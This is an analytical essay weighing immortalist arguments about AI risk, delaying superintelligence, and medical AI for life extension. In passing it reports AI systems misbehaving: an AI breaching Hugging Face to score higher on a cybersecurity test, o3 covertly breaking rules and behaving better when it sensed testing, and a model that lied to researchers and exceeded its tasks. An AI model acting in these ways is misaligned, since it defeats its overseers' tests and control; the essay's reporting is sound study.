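For someone who is certain to die of old age, this is nearly right. A man who would have died in 2055 loses 15 years if AI kills him in 2040, which is a serious loss but about the same as many people lose by dying of a heart attack at 70. His loss does not include the 1,400 years in the table, because he was never going to live them.

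The critic found the comparison far too casual, because most people do not think of aging as a risk but are horrified at the idea that something might kill them and everyone they know. This describes most people's values well. Turchin, however, starts from the view that death from aging is as much an evil as any other death. Someone who rejects that view is not an immortalist and has no reason to accept the comparison.

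Even an immortalist has selfish reasons to consider death by AI worse than death from old age. Cryonics offers people who die of old age some hope, but if AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to revive them. If a person with 40 years of natural life left gives cryonics a 5 per cent chance of adding 1,400 years, it adds 70 years on average, more than the natural life they have left. A woman of 75 may have little to lose from extinction herself, but her ten-year-old granddaughter would lose perhaps 75 years, even without a cure for aging.

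No one is certain to die of aging. A person with a one-in-ten chance of receiving a cure now, and 40 years left otherwise, can expect to live another 176 years on average. Extinction would take away all of those years. Even a small chance of a cure makes survival much more valuable, so the necessary-condition argument applies to people who still age.

However, if the one chance in ten depends on advanced AI, giving up AI would remove that chance along with the danger. The person would still die of old age, and the average would fall back to 40 years. Immortalists stand to lose so much from extinction because they expect to be cured of aging, and many of them, including Batin and Turchin, look to AI for the cure. They cannot use those extra centuries as a reason to avoid AI if AI is supposed to provide them.

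The more years of life immortalists expect from AI, the more they should want developers to make it safe. If safe AI would cure someone of aging and give them 1,400 more years on average, each percentage point of extinction risk that developers remove adds 14 years to that person's life expectancy. For someone with 40 years left and no prospect of a cure, it adds about five months. But people die of aging while developers work on safety, so the extra time is justified only if it reduces the danger.

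Some immortalists have a selfish reason to want no AGI at all. A 20-year-old who is confident that ordinary medicine will cure aging by 2080 would gain little from AGI and could lose more than a thousand years of life. Anyone who considers an AI catastrophe almost certain should also prefer to go without AGI, since even a short life is better than immediate death. Most immortalists in their fifties fit neither description. They will probably die before medicine alone cures aging, and they see at least some chance that AI will be safe.

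Turchin expects that anyone still alive when superintelligence arrives will either die at once or become practically immortal. But he accepts that progress might stop halfway, leaving AI good enough for large-scale drone warfare but too weak to defeat aging. If that is likely, immortalists have less reason to welcome each new advance, because AI would add the risk of dying in a war without stopping them from growing old.

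### Immortality for everyone or for a few

The exchange began with a post about a different danger, that a small group might use an obedient AI to kill everyone else. Its author wanted people to examine this risk and weigh it properly, and preferred to reject AI altogether. The critic therefore asked Turchin whether he really thought the first of two futures was better. In the first, a few people control an AGI that makes them immortal and wipes out the rest of humanity. In the second, nobody ever builds AGI and everyone dies naturally.

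Turchin answered that both were bad and that he was against killing people alive today. He thought a superintelligence would be misaligned if it did not provide immortality and resurrection for everyone who has ever lived.

Turchin uses the word "aligned" in an unusual way. Researchers often call an AI aligned if it pursues the goals that its developers or users intend, and by that standard an AI that helps its user commit murder is perfectly aligned. Porter separates alignment with a user from what he calls ethical or civilisational alignment, which would make even an independent superintelligence friendly to humanity. Turchin has adopted a very demanding form of the second kind, which extends to people who have already died.

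People now alive have a self-interested reason to accept most of his standard. If 10,000 people used an AI to make themselves immortal and killed everyone else, a randomly chosen person would have about a one in 800,000 chance of being among them. For nearly everyone, such an AI would be as deadly as the machine calculating pi. Immortalists who expect to be outside the group should therefore count it as unsafe, however well it obeys its owners.

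Self-interest is also some reason to revive the dead. An immortalist in his fifties may well die before superintelligence arrives, and would then want it to bring him back. Proto.life reports that Turchin has been collecting as much data about himself as he can for this purpose. But a selfish person has no reason to insist that the AI also revive a medieval peasant, a demand that comes from Fedorov.

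Turchin's standard may be impossible to meet. Most people who ever lived left no writing, portrait or identifiable remains, and if the information about them is gone, no superintelligence could restore them. Every possible AI would then be misaligned by this standard. A more workable version would require an AI to revive everyone it can and to offer immortality without imposing it, since some people do not want to live forever.

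A bigger difficulty is that Turchin's rule puts very different outcomes in the same category. An AI that cured everyone now alive but did not resurrect the dead would fail it, and so would an AI that killed everyone, even though the first would give each living person about 1,400 years of life. Someone deciding whether to build an AI needs to know which failures are tolerable, but the rule only separates perfect success from failure.

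Porter doubts that a small group would exterminate everyone else. He thinks the leaders of a great power with overwhelming AI would be more likely to disarm their rivals, and that they would soon lose control to their own machines. He considers it almost certain that superintelligence would end human rule, but does not think it would necessarily end human life. An immortalist could therefore live for a very long time under machine rule, and whether that would be desirable depends on how the machines governed. Porter's examples of bad futures include an endless dictatorship and an AI that keeps people in storage, and people who did not age would endure either for much longer.

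The critic objected that to oppose both futures, Turchin would need a way to prevent the first without halting the technology, and asked which future he would choose if he could not find one. Turchin replied with a third option, a benevolent AI that cares about the values and immortality of everyone who has ever lived. He did not say what he would choose if nobody knew how to build it.

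## Whether delaying AI makes catastrophe less likely

Batin and Turchin reject the idea of delaying AI until somebody knows how to build one that cares about everyone's survival. On pages 257 and 258 of their book, they argue that the sooner humanity becomes a spacefaring "supercivilisation", the safer it will be, and that delay only lengthens the period in which it is vulnerable. In his later plans against extinction, Turchin still listed fast technological development as a way to get through the dangerous period quickly.

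### Speed and control in the same book

Other passages instead favor restrictions. On page 193 the two men write that technology alone only raises the risk, that the decisive choice is political, and that readers should demand world control of dangerous technologies. On page 207 they want limits on dangerous research and faster work on research that protects people.

For most technologies, this advice is compatible with wanting speed. Developing a vaccine and making a virus deadlier are separate projects, and a government can pay for one while banning the other. Bostrom calls this approach differential technological development. Humanity could then move quickly towards space and safety while delaying technologies that might destroy it.

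AGI is harder to classify as a technology to restrict or to speed up, because the book describes AI both as the machine that turns the planet into computers and as the friendly AI that ends death. A government that followed page 207 would have to do both at once. It could instead speed up research on how to control an AI's goals and hold back research that makes AI more powerful. But if the safety research is behind, that means delaying AGI, which the book treats as useless on pages 257 and 258.

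World control would also take time to establish. Governments spent twelve years negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention and more than four years bringing it into force. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a comparable agreement for AI. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and dangerous research, but people would keep the safe AI applications they already have. The restrictions would last until developers could go further without risking extinction. Applying page 207 to AGI leads to something close to this proposal, which is explicitly a plan for delay.

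The passages are most consistent if Batin and Turchin object only to delay in which nobody uses the extra time to make anything safer. They are right about that kind of delay. But on this reading, the claim on pages 257 and 258 is not enough to decide whether to delay AGI, because it doesn't cover what researchers and governments could achieve in the meantime.

Colonizing space would not resolve the question either. A colony on Mars could survive a nuclear war or a pandemic on Earth, but a hostile superintelligence could follow people there.

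### Risks that build up and risks taken once

Delaying AI clearly increases some dangers, because the risks from nuclear weapons and engineered diseases accumulate with each year of waiting. By the odds the book takes from Rees, the risk is about 0.69 per cent a year. A person's own risk of dying from age or illness accumulates in the same way.

People take the risk of switching on the first superintelligence only once, whenever they build it. Delaying it from 2030 to 2031 changes that risk only if something happens during the year to make the machine safer or more dangerous. Researchers might learn how to control its goals, but computers might also become cheap enough for less careful groups to build it, in which case waiting would increase the risk.

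In practice, AI carries both one-off and ongoing risks. Companies train new frontier models every few months, and any of them might be the first to escape control, so the one-off risk is spread across successive models. Weaker systems can also do damage for as long as people run them. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), an AI system breached the AI company Hugging Face in an autonomous attempt to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Such dangers build up during a delay unless it also covers systems already in use.

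### A rule for waiting one year

Suppose developers could build superintelligence today, and that it would either kill everyone or be safe. If p0 is the probability that it kills everyone, building it today gives someone who wants to live to see safe AI a 1 − p0 chance of doing so.

If everyone waits a year, this person must first survive the year. With an annual hazard of m, the chance of that is 1 − m. Humanity must also avoid every other catastrophe, which has a chance of 1 − e. Finally, the AI that developers build at the end of the year must be safe, which has a chance of 1 − p1, where p1 is the AI risk after waiting. If these events are independent, their probabilities multiply, and waiting helps the person if:

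(1 − m)(1 − e)(1 − p1) > 1 − p0

When m and e are small, this is nearly the same as:

p0 − p1 > (1 − p0)(m + e)

The left side is how much a year's wait reduces AI risk. The right side is roughly the chance of dying during the wait, scaled down because AI would have killed some of those people anyway.

Take an AI risk of 20 per cent today and a 0.2 per cent chance of another catastrophe during the year, which is about 18 per cent per century. A person of 40 in a rich country also has about a 0.2 per cent chance of dying that year. The chance of getting through the year is therefore 0.998 × 0.998, or about 0.996. Dividing 0.8 by that gives 0.803, so waiting helps if it brings AI risk below about 19.7 per cent, a cut of 0.3 percentage points. Older people need much larger cuts:

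| Age | Chance of dying that year | Cut in AI risk needed to justify the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.2% | 0.3 points |
| 50 | 0.4% | 0.5 points |
| 70 | 2% | 1.8 points |
| 80 | 6% | 5.3 points |
| 90 | 15% | 14.3 points |

Someone with more than about a 20 per cent chance of dying within the year would be better off taking an 80 per cent chance of surviving with AI now than waiting a year for AI that was perfectly safe.

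A higher AI risk makes waiting easier to justify, because the chance people give up by waiting is worth less. If the risk today were 50 per cent, the 40-year-old would need a delay to reduce it by only 0.2 percentage points, and the 80-year-old by 3.3 points.

The rule slightly understates the case for delay because it leaves out the value of the ordinary year a person lives while waiting. It can also mislead when research takes several years to produce results. Suppose five years of work would halve AI risk, a cut of ten percentage points, but the first four years would produce nothing. Each of those four years fails the test on its own, even though a 40-year-old needs a cut of only about 1.8 points to justify the whole five-year wait. Bostrom's timing models cover such longer waits.

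This rule shows how much Batin and Turchin were assuming. If delay only lengthens the vulnerable period, p1 equals p0 and the condition becomes (1 − m)(1 − e) > 1, which can never be true, so nobody should wait, whatever their age.

A less literal version of their claim is that delay makes civilisation less safe on balance. This version leaves out individual deaths, and with the same 20 per cent AI risk it is true if waiting a year cuts that risk by less than 0.16 percentage points. If all of Rees's 0.69 per cent came from dangers other than AI, the threshold would rise to about 0.56 points for one year and 5.7 points for ten. Batin and Turchin were therefore assuming that time does very little to make AI safer, since even on the most pessimistic figure in the book they are right only if ten more years of safety work would leave a 20 per cent AI risk above about 14 per cent.

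### The choice expected by 2020

Perhaps they expected little from waiting because they thought little time was left. They forecast that humanity would choose its path between 2017 and 2020.

Some important technical choices do date from those years. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the neural network design behind today's chatbots, and in 2020 OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, used it to build GPT-3. But the forecast was wrong, because humanity did not choose between immortality and catastrophe, and governments did not take control of dangerous technologies. In July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories were still asking for "the option to buy time", in a letter that Reece (2026) quotes.

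Humanity therefore had years that Batin and Turchin had not expected. In those years, since the end of 2020, about 370 million people have died, some 250 million of them from aging by the campaigners' estimate. Rees's odds imply a risk of about 4 per cent of a civilisation-ending disaster over the same six years. No such disaster happened, but six years without one is weak evidence about a risk that small.

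Researchers used some of the time well. When the book came out, people who worried about the machine calculating pi could do little except reason about it. In 2017 a team from OpenAI and DeepMind that included the safety researcher Paul Christiano trained AI systems on people's judgements of which behaviour was better. Developers now use later versions of that method to make chatbots do what users want.

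Later work has dealt with deception directly. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written rules against covert action before acting. Across a range of tests, the model secretly broke rules or hid information 0.4 per cent of the time, down from 13 per cent before the training. However, it sometimes recognised that it was being tested and behaved better when it did, so part of the improvement might disappear in ordinary use.

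Almost all of this progress required capable models. If governments had banned AI development in 2012, safety researchers would have had the same amount of time but far less to experiment on, and the delay would have been much closer to the useless delay Batin and Turchin described. A year of delay is probably most useful when models are capable enough for researchers to study how control fails but still too weak to take over.

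Christiano thinks that stage may be nearly over. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports Christiano's prediction that AI could take over within six to twelve months at the present pace. Christiano, who helped to show that time can make AI safer, wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state.

### What the delays of 2026 have bought

AI companies have recently begun to delay their own models for safety. Axios reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause model training. In September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

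OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and people expected it to be much better at working without human help. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive the company's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. Cancelling the launch improved safety by keeping a model with known faults away from the public, but OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. When a later model passes tests that an earlier one failed, people are safer only if its developers have removed the fault. The model may instead have become better at recognising tests.

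Anthropic's delay came at an earlier stage of development. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his main reasons, which were to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that a thief would need to copy it. No safety incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to projects that included alignment.

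Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, estimated that those six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during that time.

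If that estimate is right, the delay does almost no harm to an immortalist. With the numbers used above, it is worthwhile for someone aged 80 if it lowers AI risk by at least 0.03 percentage points, and for someone aged 40 if it lowers it by at least 0.002. A hundred people working for six weeks do more than eleven years of work, and some of that work might well lower the risk by that much. Moving staff from capabilities to alignment applies the advice on page 207 within a single company, and it can improve safety without much delay. Training has not started, so it is too early to tell whether the model will be any safer.

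Amodei also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before they use it in their own AI research. Anthropic will try a wait of 14 days. Using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays would be this short because researchers would keep using the previous model, which would be only slightly worse. Amodei had argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock point out that his proposals would not provide that much time.

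The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Dario Amodei's offer to slow AI development is too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he compares the industry to a car travelling at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the offer would slow the car to 85, when it needs to stop. The comparison works if developers learn nothing about the risks along the way, since a slower pace would then only delay the same catastrophe a little. If people study the risks as development continues, a slower pace gives them more time to identify the danger, though a slowdown this small would add very little.

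The main disagreement is over how long a delay would need to be. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their computing power, have independent auditors check the figures, and limit research on making AI more capable to 15 per cent of the total. They estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year, which they think would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

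According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen and five co-authors have also proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, in work for the AI Futures Project. If it would otherwise arrive in 2030, that is a ten-year wait. Batin would be about 58 at the start and, at the death rates of a rich country, would have roughly a 10 per cent chance of dying before the end. The wait would improve his chance of reaching safe AI if it cut AI risk from 20 per cent to less than about 10. Lifland thinks many years of slowdown could cut the risk by more than that. For someone aged 80 in 2030, the wait would lower the chance of reaching safe AI even if it removed AI risk completely, because most people of that age die within ten years.

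Nobody has measured how quickly AI risk falls with time. Amodei's estimate of a year or two and Lifland's of many years are both judgements based on the same few years of experience with capable models. Researchers have found faults in those models and reduced some of them, so this experience does not support the book's assumption that waiting is useless. It also does not show that any given length of delay is enough.

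The effect of a delay also depends on who waits. If one laboratory stops while its competitors continue, it falls behind and achieves little for safety, according to a proposal for a collective pause that Fudan University summarises. A more careful developer might even lose its lead to a less careful one, in which case AI risk would rise during the wait. Lifland thinks international coordination is probably necessary because the American lead over China is far shorter than the slowdown he wants. On this point, page 193 of the book holds up better than pages 257 and 258, because a delay without the political control that Batin and Turchin demanded may not improve safety at all.

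Even a coordinated delay would be wasted if companies did not use it to make AI safer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the pacing must be predictable and verifiable, and that companies need to spend the time on serious preventive controls, which still seem to be missing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that developers agree on limits to how capable their models may become, and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. The main measure would be perplexity, which gauges how well a model predicts text.

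Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support limits on pre-training perplexity as one part of a wider system but warn that companies could game them. A very capable model that never used the letter Z, for example, would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was. Immortalists face another difficulty because a milestone has no date, and a person of 80 might die before one that a person of 40 could probably wait for.

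## Medical AI as a way to serve both aims

People aged 80 cannot wait long for safe superintelligence, but less powerful AI might help them sooner. Batin and Turchin argued this in *Artificial Intelligence in Life Extension*, published in the computing journal Informatica in 2017. Their co-authors were Sergey Markov, an AI specialist in Moscow, Alisa Zhila of IBM Watson, and David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed humanity after a global disaster. In a forum post introducing the paper to effective altruists, the five wrote that investing in life extension does not contradict building aligned AI. They argued that developing AI for medicine would let more people live to see superintelligence and would also make superintelligence safer.

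### From narrow AI to superintelligence

*Artificial Intelligence in Life Extension* follows medical AI through three stages: narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. It gives no firm dates. The authors thought that if AGI came within two decades, most people then alive could use it to live almost indefinitely, but that if it came only at the end of the century, most would die first unless a huge medical effort with weaker tools kept them alive. They planned mainly for the late date, while accepting that an early AGI would make much of this work obsolete before it produced results.

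In the narrow stage, the authors hoped most for better geroprotectors, drugs that slow aging. Many such drugs lengthen the lives of mice by 10 to 15 per cent, and the authors guessed that the gain in people would be about 5 per cent. Combining drugs might multiply the effect, but some cancel each other out, so researchers would have to test the combinations. Ten drugs at one dose each give 1,024 combinations, and twenty give more than a million. The authors proposed using a neural network to pick out the promising ones, much as DeepMind's AlphaGo picks out promising moves in the game of Go.

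The comparison with Go is too hopeful. AlphaGo could learn from millions of games against itself because a computer can apply the rules of Go exactly, but nobody can simulate an aging mouse. The most advanced animal simulation described in the 2017 paper was of a worm with 302 neurons, and it did not yet behave like the worm. A real mouse lives two or three years, so experiments on its lifespan are slow. A neural network can reduce the number of experiments, but it has few past results to learn from.

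The paper also proposed using AI to find biomarkers of aging, the measurements on which aging clocks rely, to shorten trials. A good biomarker had to be connected to the causes of death and had to reverse if aging did. Blood pressure meets the first criterion, but grey hair does not, because dyeing it does not change life expectancy.

Their survey of companies showed how much money was already going into such work. Google had set up Calico to study aging, and IBM had paid $2.6 billion for Truven, which held hundreds of millions of medical records. Among the smaller firms, Gero estimated biological age from movements recorded by wearable devices, Atomwise predicted which versions of a drug would work, and Deep Genomics predicted how genetic variations change how a cell works. They wrote only one sentence about Insilico Medicine, whose lung drug is now in phase 3. They warned that start-ups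 exaggerate to attract investors and that most projects vanish within a few years. Some large ones did too. IBM sold most of its Watson Health business in 2022, and Babylon Health, whose app they had recommended as a cheap alternative to hospitals, collapsed in 2023.

At the AGI stage, everyone would have a personal AI physician to monitor their body, adjust their drugs daily and order the pills. "Artificial scientists" would form hypotheses, run experiments in automated laboratories and publish the results. Household robots would make clinical trials cheaper by recording how patients responded to treatment. A "humoral interface" would let a computer read what the immune system has detected and give it new instructions. Later, microscopic robots in the blood would kill cancer cells and repair blood vessels.

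The authors expected superintelligence to complete this work by solving in moments problems that once took decades, and by replacing the body's cells with machines that repair themselves, perhaps leaving alone the neurons that hold a person's experiences. It could also copy minds into computers, though they did not claim to know whether a copy would be conscious. An ordinary computer would be enough if consciousness is only information, but engineers would have to build a special one if it depends on some physical process.

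The stages are now out of order. The paper cited a poll in which AI researchers expected machines to master human language around 2026. General-purpose language models did so several years sooner, before any geroprotector had been shown to lengthen a human life and before medicine had anything like the humoral interface. People already consult chatbots about their symptoms, so a crude version of the AI physician has arrived before most of the narrow tools that were meant to keep patients alive until then.

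### How many people a few extra years would save

The forum post's argument about survival has four steps:

1. Narrow AI will find drugs or combinations of drugs that add several years to life.
2. People will take them before superintelligence arrives.
3. Superintelligence will be able to stop those people dying, and will do so.
4. So tens of millions of people who would have died shortly before it arrived will live indefinitely.

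The figure of "tens of millions" in the last step is modest if aging kills about 41 million people a year, as the campaigners estimate. Delaying every death from aging by a year would allow the 41 million people who would have died in the final year before a cure to live to receive it. A three-year delay would save more than 120 million.

But a drug that slows aging does not add its three years at once. If it slows aging by 5 per cent, someone who takes it from 20 until old age gains about three years, while someone who has taken it for only ten years is biologically just six months younger than they would have been. The number of extra survivors therefore depends on how long people have been taking the drug when the cure arrives:

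| Years of use before the cure | Delay in death from aging | Extra survivors if everyone takes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 days | 2 million |
| 5 | 3 months | 10 million |
| 10 | 6 months | 20 million |
| 20 | 1 year | 41 million |
| 60 | 3 years | 123 million |

If only a quarter of the world took the drug, a decade of use would save about 5 million people. That would still be a great achievement, but well short of tens of millions. The third step also depends on superintelligence being safe. If it had a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, the expected number of people saved would fall by a fifth.

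In their 2018 draft, Turchin and colleagues reached a larger number, 250 million, by assuming that the cure arrives in 2100. They imagined five billion people born in 2020, half of whom would reach 80 without the diabetes drug metformin. Taking it from early life would add one year, which they treated as a 10 per cent cut in death rates, and they concluded that 10 per cent more people would survive. That last step is wrong, because a 10 per cent cut in death rates raises the share who reach 80 from 50 to about 54 per cent, which is about 180 million people. They also knew that five billion people would not all be born in one year. A stable population of ten billion with a life expectancy of 80 has about 125 million deaths a year, so postponing deaths by a year would save roughly that many people, half of their figure.

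From this, Turchin and colleagues calculated that saving a life would cost 24 cents, dividing the $60 million cost of a metformin trial by 250 million survivors. That figure leaves out the pills, which they priced at $500 for a lifetime's supply. Supplying five billion people would therefore cost $2.5 trillion, or $10,000 for each of the 250 million. They expected savings on medical care to cover this, which is possible if metformin delays disease. They also treated the trial as certain to succeed. But even if it had only a one-in-a-hundred chance of saving 125 million people, the trial would cost about $48 for each life it could be expected to save.

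The five authors hoped that AI would eventually do more than add a few years to people's lives. *Artificial Intelligence in Life Extension* observed that a person's probability of dying doubles about every seven years, while AI's achievements doubled every year, so progress in AI might offset the rise in mortality with age. But the yearly doubling referred to tasks such as recognising speech and images, and doubling performance on those tasks may not lower death rates at all. The authors conceded that hospitals adopt medical AI slowly and that its progress might level off.

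The modest version of the argument does little to remove the conflict over delay. If safety work postponed the cure by ten years, about 410 million people would die of aging in that time. A drug that slowed aging by 5 per cent, taken by everyone from the start of the delay, would save about 20 million of them. In general, such a drug would offset about 5 per cent of the deaths caused by a delay. If the wait began in 2030, the drug would lower Batin's chance of dying during it from about 10 per cent to about 9.8. Only a treatment that nearly stopped aging would prevent most of the deaths caused by a delay, and people who had that treatment would have little need for superintelligence to cure aging.

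Better drugs are worth having whether or not anyone delays AI. Turchin and colleagues suggested that they could also help with AI safety, because solving alignment may take decades and the people working on it will age. In 2018 Yudkowsky was about to turn 39 and Bostrom was 45, while physicists are most productive at 48, by the estimate the draft cites. Slowing the two men's aging by 5 per cent over the eight years since then would have made them about five months younger, so this benefit too would be small without much stronger drugs.

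### Keeping people inside the system

The post's other argument, about safety, relies partly on brain-computer interfaces, which pass signals between a brain and a machine. Companies would develop them first to treat disease, because patients need them and health systems will pay for them. Better interfaces would make advanced AI more likely to develop connected to people than separately from them. A human mind would then remain part of the AI and direct its goals.

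Batin and Turchin had already expressed a preference for merging people into a single intelligence on page 123 of their book. *Artificial Intelligence in Life Extension* turns this preference into a plan for what it calls the Upgrade Net. Patients who wanted to fight aging would first form organisations to share medical data, run trials and campaign. Later they would connect their brains directly, with an AI "firewall" controlling what each person shared. Each would then gain an AI assistant that worked almost as an extra layer of the brain, and finally the boundary between brain and computer would blur. People could back up their minds and choose how much of their memory and independence to keep.

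The foundation's circle took the first step in 2017, when Open Longevity held a two-week school in Montenegro. Participants attended lectures, took blood tests at their own expense and tried a calorie-restricted diet. Turchin and colleagues report that the organisers' work cost $10,000 and that most participants' health indicators improved significantly. The control group took the tests but did not follow the diet. Its members had chosen this themselves and may have differed from the dieters in other ways, so the improvement is weak evidence for the diet. The school showed that volunteers will pay to supply data, but the later steps needed technology that nobody had.

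Most of that technology is still missing. Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded partly so that people could keep up with AI, put its first implant in a patient in January 2024 and had about twenty users by early 2026. The implant lets people with paralysis move a cursor or control other devices by thinking, which is a great gain for them. But it records through 1,024 electrodes in a brain of some 86 billion neurons, and it is very far from a link through which a person could supervise a superintelligence. Meanwhile, hundreds of millions of people have begun to use AI systems that contain no human mind. The plan needed brain interfaces to mature before separate general AI did, and that will not happen unless something slows general AI down considerably.

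Better interfaces would not solve this problem even if they arrived in time. An AI that thinks thousands of times faster than a person must either act without its human part's approval, which leaves the person with no control over what it does, or wait for that approval. If it waits, a rival system with no human part will outperform it, and companies and armies will be tempted to remove the person. In chess, a human working with a program could once beat the program alone, but the best programs now gain little or nothing from a human partner.

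Signals can also travel the other way. The 2017 paper suggests that simple interfaces could control people's emotions to prevent suicide and violence such as road rage. A machine with that kind of control can also influence the person who is supposed to direct it. If an AI could change what its human part wanted, the human's agreement would no longer show that the AI's goals were good.

The authors also hoped that the Upgrade Net would become a kind of global police force, detecting terrorists and preventing anyone from creating a dangerous AI elsewhere. They expected it to be safe because human minds would bring human values with them, but humans have also run police states. Much would depend on who joined first and whether others could refuse. An organisation able to stop every rival AI could also stop anyone who tried to correct its mistakes.

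### Whether an AI built to heal would stay benevolent

The rest of the safety argument does not depend on implants. Medical AI exists to preserve life, while military AI is often meant to destroy it. If an AI keeps the values of the people who built it, one that grew out of medicine should be less dangerous. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, counts against this. *Artificial Intelligence in Life Extension* therefore argues only that medical AI may be safer if the thesis has exceptions. Elsewhere, the published text suggests that superintelligence based on medical AI "could be safer" than the military kind, but the journal's online abstract is less careful and concludes that it is "intrinsically safer".

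They also gave reasons for the opposite view. Studying the brain closely enough to repair it could show developers how to build AI that imitates it, which Bostrom considers dangerous. Armies also control their systems more tightly than hospitals do, so a medical AI might have more freedom to improve itself until nobody could stop it. In the forum post, they accepted that runaway self-improvement could happen with any AI.

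Most medical AI has no goals that could survive such a process. Insilico's system generates and scores molecules, but the aim of helping patients belongs to the chemists who use it. If engineers built a general AI with the same techniques, they would have to give it goals separately, and controlling those goals would be as hard for them as for anyone else.

Even an AI with a medical goal could pursue it disastrously. If told to minimise the number of people who fall ill, it could prevent births so that there would be fewer people to get sick. If told to keep everyone's biological age low, it might find a drug that changed the blood proteins an aging clock measures but did not delay the patient's death. The problem is the same as with the machine that calculates pi, although these goals sound kinder. A developer can rule out the harmful results they foresee, but a superintelligence could find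 others that nobody had foreseen.

There is some evidence that what people train an AI to do affects its wider character. In 2025 several research groups trained ordinary language models to give harmful medical advice, and some of the models also began to express hostility towards people in conversations unrelated to medicine. This gives some support to the foundation's idea, since training in good medical care might have the opposite effect. But a model that behaves kindly in tests may not do so when it is far more powerful and nobody can check its work. Safety researchers also already train general models to behave well without specialising them in medicine.

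The contrast between medical and military AI has also become less useful. One of the co-authors wrote below the post that they were comparing AGI that grew out of medicine with AGI from the military, another government agency, a private company or an open project. But most of the medical AI they surveyed came from private companies. In 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and biologists and doctors use the same companies' models. A single general system can now draft both a treatment plan and a military plan, so whoever builds the first AGI probably won't have to choose between the two purposes.

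### Slowing general AI but not medical AI

Even if medicine does not make general AI safe, governments might still delay general AI while letting narrow medical tools continue. Effective altruists debated this on their forum in 2023, after critics of a proposed moratorium on AI development objected that people with terminal illnesses could not wait. The essayist who began the discussion favoured slowing down, although she had grandparents in their nineties and accepted that delay would do terrible harm. She estimated that AI could do the work of hundreds of millions of biomedical researchers, compared with the tens of thousands of top researchers working now, and could cure within years diseases that might otherwise last until 2200.

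One commenter replied that the choice need not be so hard, because the danger seemed to come from large language models, while medical progress came from other kinds of AI. Caution about language models would therefore not delay medicine, although the commenter conceded that one might someday automate medical research. Another participant objected that AI biologists were extremely dangerous too, and thought that a model that understood viral genomes as well as GPT-4 understood language would already threaten civilisation, though perhaps not the species. A third wrote that people could cure cancer without AGI and should look for a middle way between stopping all AI and building everything. Someone else proposed giving up AGI and using biotechnology to make people more intelligent, but admitted that this would take much longer.

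The first commenter was right about some important tools. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which won its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, predicts the shapes of proteins. It cannot make plans or deceive anyone. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 with thousands of times less computing power than outside researchers estimate for GPT-4, so a limit on very large training runs would not affect it.

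The distinction between narrow medical AI and general AI is less clear in newer work. In 2025 OpenAI and the longevity company Retro Biosciences reported on a small, narrow model that they had adapted from GPT-4o, a general language model, and trained on biological data. It redesigned two of the proteins that scientists use to turn adult cells back into stem cells. In laboratory dishes, the new versions raised markers of that change more than fiftyfold compared with the natural ones. The same year the research organisation FutureHouse described Robin, a system that combines several general language models. Robin proposed treating dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness in old age, with a drug that doctors already use for glaucoma. It then chose further experiments and analysed the results, while people did the laboratory work.

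Neither result has been shown to help a patient, but they suggest what each kind of AI is good for. A specialised model can solve one difficult problem, such as predicting how a protein folds. A general model can read the literature and choose what to investigate next, which the artificial scientists of the 2017 paper would need to do. If more capable general models were delayed, biologists could keep using Robin as long as the rules allowed existing systems, as the agreement proposed by Scher and his colleagues would, but they would have to do without its much better successors.

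The objection about dangerous biology needs a separate answer, because a model that helps researchers understand how viruses spread or how chemicals damage the body can also help someone cause harm, even if it has no goals and cannot hold a conversation. Such models can be small, so limits on computing power might not cover them. Developers and governments would have to control access to particular data and abilities. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model released in 2025, excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from its training data. Turchin and colleagues made a similar distinction between treatments, arguing that simple chemical geroprotectors carry no risk of a global catastrophe, but that gene therapies using artificial viruses might.

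Sorted in this way, the foundation's programme divides roughly as follows:

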